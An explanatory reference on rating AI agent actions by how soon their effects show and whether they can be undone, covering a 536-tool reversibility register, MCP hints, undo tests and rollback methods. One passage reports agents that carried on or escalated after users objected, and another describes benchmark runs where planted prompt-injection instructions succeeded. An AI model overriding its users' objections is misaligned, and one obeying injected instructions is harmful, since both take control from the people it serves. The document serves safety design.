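# Rating AI agent actions by how soon their effects show and whether they can be undone

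## What the ratings measure and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a language model that can use outside programs and services, called tools, to do things as well as write text. Each request to a tool is a *tool call*. A tool call can send an email, move money or change a file, and most agents can make dozens in a few minutes. Researchers have therefore proposed rating actions in advance, so that an agent may take some freely and must ask a person about others. Most of these ratings describe whether anyone can undo the action, and far fewer describe how long its effect takes to show.

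Suppose an agent at a small company makes four mistakes in one minute. It emails a customer the wrong price. It pays an invoice whose bank details a fraudster has altered. It releases a code change that miscalculates tax in the quarterly statements. It gives a colleague access to a folder that holds salary records as well as the project files she needs.

The customer will probably write back within the hour, and the company can apologise and quote the right price, though the customer will still know the wrong one. The real supplier will not complain until the invoice is overdue, perhaps a month later, and by then the fraudster will have had time to empty the account. The tax error will not show until the quarter ends. Engineers can restore the old code in minutes, but someone has to correct every statement already sent. The colleague may never open the salary records in the folder. If she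 does, an administrator can withdraw her access in seconds, but she will still know what she read.

### The terms

The *delay to observable effect* is the time from an action until someone able to respond could see its effect. It is under an hour for the wrong price and about a month for the invoice. The *detection lag* is the time from when the effect becomes observable until someone notices it. The *recovery window* is the period after an action in which someone can still undo or compensate for it.

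An action is *reversible* if someone with the authority can restore the earlier state exactly. It is *compensable* if the earlier state can't be restored exactly but a further action can produce an acceptable one at a bounded cost, as a refund often does. It is *irreversible* if no available action can restore the earlier state or produce an acceptable substitute.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts tool calls into five recovery classes, sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last requirement excludes many actions. *L3M* (2026), which describes a software environment for running agents, has a separate tier for effects where the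 environment can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen what the agent did.

The line between compensable and irreversible actions is less settled, and published schemes classify the same act differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as an example of compensation. *CoAgent* (2026), on several agents sharing one system, treats external email and payments as impossible to reverse. Both positions are defensible. They differ on whether a correction leaves things in an acceptable state, which depends on what the message said and who read it.

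Delay also differs from persistence, which is how long an effect lasts once it has begun. A faulty script that runs on the last day of the year and takes a website down for ten minutes has a long delay and a short effect. Deleting the only copy of a photograph has an immediate and permanent effect. Severity, the amount of harm, is also a separate property. A typing error in a sent email is irreversible but trivial, while switching off a hospital's booking system for an hour may be fully reversible but very serious. Waghmare and Sufi make the same distinction and warn that a compensable action can still hurt people before the compensation arrives.

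*Task duration* is how long a task takes, and a figure for it means little unless the reader knows whether it is a skilled person's time or the agent's. The best-known measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

### When recovery is possible in practice

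An undo button helps only if somebody presses it in time. Let $D$ be the delay to observable effect, $N$ the detection lag, $R$ the time people need to decide on a recovery and start it, and $W$ the recovery window. An action is recoverable in practice only if

$$D + N + R \le W.$$

This reference introduces the inequality, which is not part of a published scheme. For a file with a permanent version history, $W$ is unlimited, so even a slow response is fast enough. An irreversible action has a $W$ of zero, so a check is useful only before the call.

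In the altered invoice example, with invented numbers, the payment appears on the company's bank statement after one day, with the name of the account holder, so $D = 1$. A bookkeeper checks the statements every fourteen days, so on average she reaches a payment seven days after it appears, and $N = 7$. She needs a day to ring the supplier and file a request with the bank, so $R = 1$. The sum is nine days, so the payment looks recoverable if the bank can retrieve the money for ten days.

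That conclusion holds for the average payment, but for only a little more than half of all payments. If payments fall evenly across the bookkeeper's fortnight, $N$ can be anything from zero to fourteen days, and the payment can be recovered only if $N$ is eight or less. The probability of that is 8/14, or 57%. If she checked every week instead, with the same payment and bank rules, $N$ would never exceed seven days and every such payment would meet the condition. All four quantities vary from one occasion to the next, so the probability that $D + N + R \le W$ is more useful than a comparison of averages, which can hide a large share of failures.

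$D$ also depends on what the records contain. If the statement listed only an amount, the first evidence of fraud would be the supplier's complaint after a month, however often someone checked the statement. Meeting the condition ensures only that the attempt to recover the money starts in time, so the bank may still fail to get it back.

A successful recovery also doesn't cancel the harm done in the meantime. If a code release overcharges 200 customers a day for nine days, 1,800 people need refunds, even if engineers then restore the old version perfectly. For effects that build up over time, $D + N + R$ is therefore a rough measure of the damage as well as a test of whether recovery can start.

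*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes a related condition at a much smaller scale. It splits the response time of an agent operating a graphical interface into three intervals: from a change on the screen to its observation, from observation to decision, and from decision to the arrival of the action. The time left before the window closes is the "receipt-time slack". In one experiment, the researchers kept the agent's order the same and varied only its delivery delay, from 0 to 40 milliseconds, to test whether lateness alone decided success. The arithmetic is much the same as in the inequality above, although in the paper the agent responds to the world and in the inequality people respond to the agent.

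### What is known about the delays

The available measurements mostly count an agent's steps, not hours. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They marked three steps in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median error came at step 7, the median point of no return around step 12 and the median first sign around step 16, so signs of trouble typically appeared only after the point of no return.

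The median step for the error and the median step for the point of no return are about five steps apart, but this difference is misleading because the median gap within a single run was one step. About 39% of the runs left no step for recovery, while 239 stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Two things limit how far these figures generalize. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as unrecoverable when the agent did not recover, though a person with a backup might well have done so. They also took the timings only from failed runs, but in 71% of the successful runs the agent corrected at least one error.

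Agents that use ordinary desktop applications show a similar pattern. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), the median error surfaced 17 steps after its root cause, and 78.1% of errors surfaced at least three steps later.

Once the evidence exists, whether anyone notices it depends heavily on its form. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the tools that agents were using. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong but plausible value. A person reading the same output might do better or worse, but these rates suggest that $N$ can be long even when the evidence is in plain view.

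*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides the one detailed record in calendar time, from a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and ran. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed but every automatic check reported that all was well. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent saved some notes under a filename that the surrounding software reserved for control messages, so every reply to the user came out blank. In the longest, a permission block made backups to an external disk fail repeatedly and also made the diagnostic tools return empty results that looked normal. People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, and finding a problem took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so they don't show how long failures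 typically go undetected, but they do show that $D + N$ can be much larger than $R$.

A realistic estimate of $R$ has to include the time it takes to regain control of the agent, because a person may notice an error and still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents between agents and their users, describes cases like this. In 25 of 42 such cases, the agent carried on or escalated after the user had objected.

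### Databases and the economics of waiting

The idea of compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga", a long transaction that a database runs as a series of short ones, each paired with a compensating transaction. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and one, in that order. A compensation reverses the practical effect of a step, as cancelling a seat reservation does, but doesn't necessarily return the database to its exact earlier state, because other users may have changed it since. Waghmare and Sufi cite SagaLLM, a 2025 system that applies transactional compensation to multi-agent planning, as a precedent for their own work.

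Compensation usually needs preparation. A command that deletes a database doesn't record what the database contained. *CoAgent* therefore splits each tool into three parts, one that saves what an undo would need, one that carries out the action, and one that can restore the earlier state. The saved information disappears once the agent's session commits, so recovery is possible only until then. If a tool's action can't be undone, the system delays the call until every agent ahead in the queue has committed its work.

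The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, there is value in keeping the ability to choose differently as information comes in. They called this "quasi-option value" (recounted in Li 2026, *Metis AI*).

A small calculation shows how irreversibility alone can change the best choice. An agent holds an invoice for $4,000 that has a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Paying today earns an $80 discount and paying tomorrow earns $60, and by tomorrow the supplier will have confirmed whether the invoice is real. Paying today is worth 0.99 × $80 minus 0.01 × $4,000, or $39.20 on average. Waiting is worth 0.99 × $60, or $59.40, because the agent never pays the fraudster. If the bank could return a misdirected payment in full, paying today would be worth $79.20 and there would be no reason to wait.

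Li concludes that maximising expected value is the wrong approach when an error is unbounded and unrecoverable, partly because it treats the choice as a single calculation. The example suggests a narrower fault, since maximising expected value goes wrong there only when the options are limited to paying or not paying. If waiting is included as an option, maximising expected value leads to waiting. The practical question for an agent is therefore whether it can pause and ask.

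### Government criteria

Canada's federal government uses a risk scale that includes both the reversibility and the duration of a decision's effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as those on benefits, into four impact levels. In the April 2024 text, Level I decisions often led to impacts that were "reversible and brief", Level II to "likely reversible and short-term" ones, Level III to ones that were difficult to reverse and ongoing, and Level IV to "irreversible and perpetual" ones. A human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), from November of that year, softened some of the wording, for instance to "potentially ongoing" at Level III, but still paired reversibility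 with duration. According to the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets the level, levels vary with the duration and reversibility of the decision.

Duration here means how long an impact lasts, so a decision whose harm appears after five years can have the same level as one whose harm appears the same day. The scale also assumes that duration and irreversibility rise together, so it has no obvious place for an impact that is brief but irreversible. Nobody can infer a system's reversibility from its final level, because the part of the questionnaire that covers reversibility and duration also covers rights, health and economic interests, and accounts for at most 52 of 169 risk points.

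Singapore's criteria apply more directly to agents. Its government launched a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026 to guide organisations that deploy agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, says that the risk from an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update later in the year added the use of third-party agents and system complexity as factors in how likely a risk is to occur.

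Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, given the technical means available, before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list. However, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Severity therefore overrides reversibility in the article, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat the two separately. The article lists the intensity of the harm as a separate criterion and does not include delay.

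### Detection, and the missing rating for delay

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, uses reversibility to decide how closely to watch an agent. Its *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. The need for these systems is greater when a failure could be more serious (stakes), when it would be harder to correct (reversibility), and when the agent's design allows it to do more (affordances), such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

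Its illustrative table classes financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. It classes work in a test environment as reversible, along with actions taken through outside services that offer reversal under certain conditions. These categories are coarse, since some deleted files have backups and some payments can be reversed.

In the inequality, real-time detection shortens $N$ and an automatic halt shortens $R$, but neither changes $D$. A monitor can catch a payment that looks wrong when the agent makes it, but if the altered invoice looks genuine, the monitor has nothing to detect yet. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit in coding runs. A second model that read the runs as they progressed flagged at most 8.7% of the failures before the point of no return.

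A brief search found no published scheme that rates agent actions by their delay to observable effect, though some proposals cover related quantities. Waghmare and Sufi's records for each tool include an optional field for the undo window, which corresponds to $W$. Wu suggests that operators report percentiles of how long failures go undetected. This would measure $D + N$ for a whole system after the fact, but would not predict $D$ or $N$ for a single action.

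The closest precedent for rating delay comes from outside AI. *Prometheus unbound*, Klinke and Renn's work on evaluating and classifying risks, lists eight criteria, with separate entries for persistency, irreversibility and "delay effects". It defines delay as the latency between an initial event and the impact of the damage. This is not quite $D$, because damage can occur long before anyone can see it.

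## A published register of 536 agent tools

With their November 2026 preprint, Waghmare and Sufi published a register that assigns each of 536 tools a class on a reversibility scale. When an agent proposes a call, a companion program looks up the tool's class and, if it is high enough, pauses for a person's approval. To test the classes, Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of the actions and tried to undo them.

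The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. A company offers its data or tools through a server, which AI applications connect to. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month. A workable rating scheme for MCP tools could therefore apply to many agents.

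### The five classes

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the agent's principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget that a person approved beforehand |
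| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. A person can still authorise an R4 call explicitly. If a call has several effects, the most serious one sets the class.

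Class R1 covers reversible actions, R2 covers compensable ones and R4 covers irreversible ones. R3 combines actions that are hard to undo with changes to access rights, even those an administrator could reverse in seconds. Waghmare and Sufi list this combination among the scheme's limitations.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration, so a full record such as an audit log isn't enough by itself. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that withdraws an offer after an outside supplier has already acted on it. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't reverse what the supplier did.

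Deliberately sending content to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, though other schemes rate sent messages differently. If a call changes something and sends a notification as a side effect, its class depends only on whether someone can undo the change. The distinction between a deliberate disclosure and an incidental notification is unclear, which causes problems in the review described below.

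Each class also describes a call that succeeds as requested. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent submits a payment for an invoice and receives no acknowledgement. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money it never paid. The payment tool's class doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know whether there is a payment to undo.

### Arguments, unknown calls and saved copies

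The same tool can do very different things depending on its arguments, the details an agent supplies with a call. A file-editing tool may rewrite a file or only preview the change. The register gives each tool a base class for its broadest effect, and some tools also have rules that assign a lower class to narrower calls. The program tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class normally stands.

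A rule that lowers the class has to describe a specific harmless form of the call. Checking that the call contains no obviously dangerous words isn't enough, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data.

The program gave the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules across 40 tools. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the rules, so the result shows that the program follows the rules but is no evidence that the rules are right.

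A call that the program doesn't recognise gets R4, unless the tool comes with usable information from a trusted server. This default is cautious, but it triggers an approval request for every harmless tool that nobody has rated yet.

An organisation can lower the class of some actions by preparing for them. An agent's edit to a private file can count as R1 if the organisation saves a copy first and states how to restore it and how long the copy will be kept. Before the call goes ahead, the program must have confirmation that the copy was saved; otherwise, the original class applies. A saved file can't lower the class of a payment, an access change or a disclosure. The organisation has to save and restore the copy itself, whereas the system in *CoAgent* does both.

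### What the register contains

The register puts 333 tools in R0 (62.1%), 31 in R1 (5.8%), 18 in R2 (3.4%), 39 in R3 (7.3%) and 115 in R4 (21.5%). Most tools either change nothing (R0) or count as irreversible (R4). Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are R4 and only 15% are R1.

These are proportions of tools. The proportions of calls could be quite different, since an agent may use one tool a thousand times and another never. The figures are also based on draft judgements that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

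### Comparison with the hints that tools declare

MCP already has a simple way for a server to describe its tools. In the Model Context Protocol schema, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- whether the tool only reads;
- whether its changes may be destructive;
- whether repeating a call has no additional effect;
- whether the tool deals with an open world of outside entities, as a web search does.

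If a server leaves the hints out, the client should assume the least safe value for all four. According to the schema, hints may also be wrong, and clients should never base decisions on hints from a server they don't trust.

To compare the hints with the register, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool that deals with outside entities becomes R4. Of the remaining tools, those whose changes may be destructive become R3 and the rest become R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint describes compensation. Trofimov and Novikov also found gaps in the hints. They listed eight capabilities that software needs to prevent problems such as duplicate payments and effects that outlive a cancelled task, none of which the hints could fully express.

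Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of the 536 tools. The two sets of classes agreed for 363 tools and differed for 118, or 24.5%. The class based on the hints was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. All 13 R2 tools in the comparison necessarily differed.

More than two-thirds of all the differences come from one coarse rule in the conversion, which assigns R4 only to tools that aren't marked read-only and that deal with outside entities. In 81 of the 85 cases where the hints gave a higher class, that class was R4. A finer conversion might remove many of these differences, but it still could not produce an R2.

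If an agent must ask for approval from R2 upwards, 57 of the 118 differences don't affect whether it asks. The largest group of these is 32 tools that the register puts in R3 and the hints put in R4. Of the other 61 tools, relying on the hints would add an approval request for 41 and remove one for 20, including ten that the hints describe as read-only and the register puts in R4. Either the hints or the register may be wrong about those ten.

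Hints are also much less common than this comparison suggests. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers they could reach through the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% had no hints. One publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, supplied 45% of the tools, and without it the share with no hints was 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of servers had no hints. Hints are more common on reference servers, the example servers that accompany the protocol, and Waghmare and Sufi's register includes several of those.

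Even with more hints, an agent's operator would still have to trust the servers that supply them. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes hints, which remain useful when some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. It recommends enforcing contracts elsewhere, for instance in the software that runs the agent. A class that lets an agent skip approval is closer to a contract, which is a reason to keep such classes in a register that the operator controls.

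### The review

Sufi, one of the preprint's two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two payment-service tools unrated because there was too little evidence about how they work. Sufi's ratings matched the register's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The match rate of 50.7% measures how often two sets of fallible judgements agree in this review. It does not measure accuracy, which would require correct answers to compare with. The AI system that assisted Sufi made mistakes too. For example, it suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

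The sample also doesn't match the register's proportions, because it included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. The review's ratings matched the register's for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but for only one of 31 R1 tools. If each class were weighted by its size in the register, the match rate would be about 74%.

The review also doesn't show independent agreement. Sufi helped create the scheme, and AI helped produce both the register and the review. Sufi rated the first nine tools one at a time with explanations, then approved batches of AI-proposed ratings for the other 139. Waghmare and Sufi report none of the standard statistics for agreement between raters, such as Cohen's kappa, which require at least two people to rate the same items separately.

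The review does identify R1 as a weak point. Sufi moved 15 of the 31 R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The program runs R1 tools without asking for approval, so all 30 moved to classes where it has to ask. The blurred line around notifications may explain part of this, since a reviewer who counts every possible observer will rarely conclude that no outsider saw a change. If Sufi's ratings are right, hardly any of the tools that change something are safe to run without approval.

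### Testing whether the undo works

A better way to check a class is to perform the action and try to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi did this for tools chosen because the register includes specific claims about how to undo their actions. The results show how a plausible claim can turn out to be wrong, but not how often recovery works in general.

Several tests used Git, a program for keeping versions of code. A commit saves a set of changes as a new version. The register puts the commit tool in R1 because a soft reset command can remove the latest commit from the branch without changing the files. In ordinary cases the reset restored everything the researchers measured. But when a merge of two lines of work was still pending, the reset lost the markers that record the merge. The R1 label therefore holds only when no merge is pending, a condition the register didn't include.

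Another Git tool clears the staging area, where developers collect changes for the next commit. This leaves the working files unchanged. But if a developer staged one version of a file and then kept editing, adding the file back stages the newer version instead of the one they had chosen to commit.

The researchers ran similar tests on SQLite, a small database program. The register rates creating a table as R2 and lists deleting the table as the compensation. Deleting the table restored the database exactly unless the table numbered its rows automatically, in which case SQLite left an empty internal table behind. A small leftover like this is acceptable in R2 but not in R1.

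Changing data in SQLite is rated R4 in the register. The database had already made each change permanent by the time the tool reported back, so the usual rollback command could not undo it. But when the researchers had saved the old values beforehand, they could write them back. The base class of R4 is therefore right for an agent that hasn't saved the old values, but too high for one that has.

The browser tests covered what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes its tab. Reopening the tab restored the text in an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. If the page had saved a local copy after every edit, the full text came back in all three, even when the researchers opened the page afresh. They automated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference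 in results.

The register puts closing a tab in R3 regardless of what the page contains. In these tests, the same action ranged from fully recoverable to a complete loss, and the outcome can't be predicted from the tool's name. The result also depended on when recovery began. In Chromium and Firefox, the unsaved text could be recovered by reopening the closed tab, but the text box came back empty after the whole browser had restarted.

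### When an undo erases later work

Suppose an agent changes the delivery date in a shared contract at ten o'clock, and at half past ten a colleague adds a warranty clause elsewhere in the document. At eleven, the manager notices that the date is wrong and restores the copy that the system saved just before the agent's edit. This brings back the old date but also removes the warranty clause.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to recover from an edit like this. The first always restores the saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, separates the agent's changes from the colleague's and removes only the agent's. Each gave the same result on all four versions of the test file.

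| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| In a different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

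At a quarter past ten, restoring the copy would have been the simplest and safest way to undo the agent's action. By eleven, restoring it would destroy a colleague's work, so a merge is better. If the colleague had also edited the delivery date, neither automatic method would be safe, and a person would have to decide what to write on that line. The safest way to undo an action can therefore change over time, even though the action and the saved copy stay the same.

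The same thing happened in the Git and SQLite tests. The soft reset removes whichever commit is latest. After another contributor had added a commit, the reset took that commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, somebody added a row to the table that the agent had created, and deleting the table erased the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the original state would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test must check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

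A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly an agent's edit can become harder to undo. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file at random times, once every two days on average, and one edit in ten touches the line the agent changed. Restoring the saved copy is harmless as long as nobody has edited the file since, which has probability $e^{-t/2}$ after $t$ days. A merge works as long as nobody has touched the agent's line, which has probability $e^{-t/20}$. These probabilities are 61% and 95% after one day, and 1% and 64% after nine days.

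This complicates the recovery window $W$ in the inequality $D + N + R \le W$. A permanent version history makes $W$ unlimited only if the aim is just to recover the old text. If the aim is also to keep everyone's later work, each method has its own window, and other people's edits determine when it closes. An action that is easy to reverse at first can therefore become hard to reverse if the error takes a long time to become observable.

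### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how their program would affect agents as they work. They took 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and counted how many calls different policies would have paused for approval. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old. In 1,209 runs, the agent did ordinary tasks such as changing airline bookings. The other 949 included malicious instructions planted in material the agent might read, an attack known as prompt injection.

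The tested program includes a session guard. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the guard raises the rating to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. The main comparison was with a simple read/write rule, which pauses for every write and no reads.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular call in 29 of them. The session guard would have paused before that call in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule would have done so in 18.

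All 11 extra cases depend on how the policy treats web reading. A request to open a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site, for instance in the page's address, so the guard treats it as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads instead, the count fell back to 18. All 11 cases also came from one set of tasks involving the workplace chat service Slack.

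Treating web requests as possible leaks makes good sense, but it doesn't require five classes. An earlier version of the policy, which put every web visit in R4, also caught all 29. It made 1,911 approval requests in the ordinary runs, compared with the guard's 1,904. The replay is therefore better evidence for treating web requests as possible leaks than for the scale as a whole.

Second, the program did not reduce approval requests. Across the ordinary runs, it would have produced 1,904 requests and the read/write rule 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each. This is disappointing because part of the appeal of a graded scale is that agents could make easily reversible changes without asking. In each of the 1,112 customer-service runs, which make up most of the ordinary runs, the two policies would have produced the same number of requests.

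This is probably because few changes are R1, and the program lets only R1 changes through without asking. Two features of the scheme could reduce the number of requests, but they had little chance to do so in the replay. The replay set the pre-approved budget for R2 actions to zero. It also simulated saving copies of files before the agent added to them, but only one addition in the ordinary runs qualified, so the total fell by one request. A large R2 budget might reduce the total further, but nobody has measured by how much.

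All these figures come from old recordings. The replay kept counting after the point where a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next, and it can't show whether a person would have recognised the attack and refused.

### Where the classes leave out time

None of the five classes measures how long an action's effects take to show. A tool's record can include an undo window, but this doesn't show when anyone could first see that recovery is needed.

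Suppose an agent makes two private file edits, both correctly rated R1. One changes the agenda for tomorrow's meeting, and the other changes a formula in a budget. Colleagues update the budget every week, but nobody reads its total until the end of the year. The suggested policy for both edits is to act and then notify. Someone will probably notice an error in the agenda while the saved copy is still safe to restore. By the time anyone questions the budget, the file will contain months of other people's work, and restoring the copy would erase that work.

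The budget edit's R1 rating applies at the moment of the call and may no longer hold when somebody needs to act on it. A partial remedy is to base the rating on the state of the system at the time instead of a fixed label, as *POLAR* (2026) does when it searches for actions that would undo a proposed call.

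## Computing a rating by searching for an undo action

The class given to a tool in a register records somebody's judgement, but software can also compute a rating from how actions relate to each other. If an agent has one tool that creates files and another that deletes them, software can work out that creating a file is reversible. The rating can change when the available tools or the state of the system changes. People still have to describe what each tool does, and any mistake in a description carries over into the ratings.

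### Changing a request halfway through

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses reversibility to work out the cost of a user changing a request while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. The irreversible class also includes actions for which compensation would be prohibitively expensive. A sent email counts as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's register puts it in R4.

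The name of the idempotent class is misleading. An operation is normally called idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, and the paper's formula for the class matches that definition. Deleting a file fits the formula, even though it changes something. The class makes sense only if it also requires that the action not change the outside world.

Suppose the new request conflicts with something the agent has already done. If the agent only read a file, there is nothing to undo. If the action was reversible, the agent has to perform the inverse action, which usually takes little work. If it was compensable, the agent has to perform a compensating action, and if it was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new request. No planner can avoid these consequences, because the action has already happened.

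The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so the result is mainly useful for showing where the costs come from. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reducing them requires changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding cancellation functions or leaving irreversible steps until last. A planner can also do some of this, since it often chooses the order of the steps.

### The reversibility ratio

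To compare tasks before an agent starts, Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools available for task } T}{\text{number of all tools available for task } T}$$

They infer that a run of $n$ actions will contain, on average, at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions with unavoidable costs. This doesn't follow, because the ratio counts the available tools without weighting them by how often the agent uses each one.

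Suppose an agent has eight tools for searching and drafting, one for booking and one for paying. Its ratio is 0.8, so a run of 20 actions should contain at least four that are hard to revise. But if the agent searches and drafts 18 times, books once and pays once, only two are hard to revise. If it books and pays for ten trips in a row, all 20 are. Even a booking needs no revision if it suits the new request as well as the old one.

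One of the paper's runs shows the same problem. The ratio was 0.25, and the agent had taken nine steps when the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The formula gives at least 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, costly actions, but there was only one, a proposal the agent had already sent. Weighting each tool by its expected share of calls would give a better estimate, but nobody can work out those shares from a list of tools.

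### Rolling back or starting again

Zhai and colleagues also tested a method they call the Revision Absorber, which handles new requests. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It then, as far as possible, undoes or compensates for everything from that action onwards, and replans the rest of the task.

The test used three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The researchers varied the tools to produce four reversibility ratios, from 1.0 down to 0.25. They ran DeepSeek-V3, an older language model, 1,008 times across seven ways of responding to a new request. The request arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. A second language model scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The main results were:

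| Response to the new request | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Carry on under the new request without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

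The Absorber discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, with no statistically clear difference in quality. But it took only 9% fewer steps in total, and it used 17% more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

The timing of the request also favoured the Absorber, because the conflict was always with the agent's latest action and there was almost nothing to roll back. In a separate test with a scripted substitute for the language model, the request sometimes arrived after all the costly actions. The Absorber then discarded 2.10 steps and the restart discarded 7.67, less than four times as many. A late request can also make the Absorber undo good work. If an agent sends a proposal with the wrong menu and then books a hall that suits either menu, rolling back to the proposal also cancels the hall.

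The results only weakly support the reversibility ratio. The quality gap between the Absorber and an agent that knew the final request from the start was 0.19 at a ratio of 1.0, 0.77 at 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. Having some tools whose effects were difficult to reverse made revision harder, but having more did not widen the gap further.

The method also needs a model that can plan well after a rollback. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the request (2.08) and below a full restart (2.48).

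### How POLAR searches for an undo

*POLAR* rates a call before the agent makes it and blocks any change for which it can't find a good enough undo. The search relies on a hand-written model of the domain, such as airline bookings. The model uses five relations to describe each tool that changes something.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the change | $w$ |
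| Bounded reversibility | The tool can reverse its own change while a stated condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool partly undoes the change, at a named loss | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The call sends something out or hands the case to a person | 0 |

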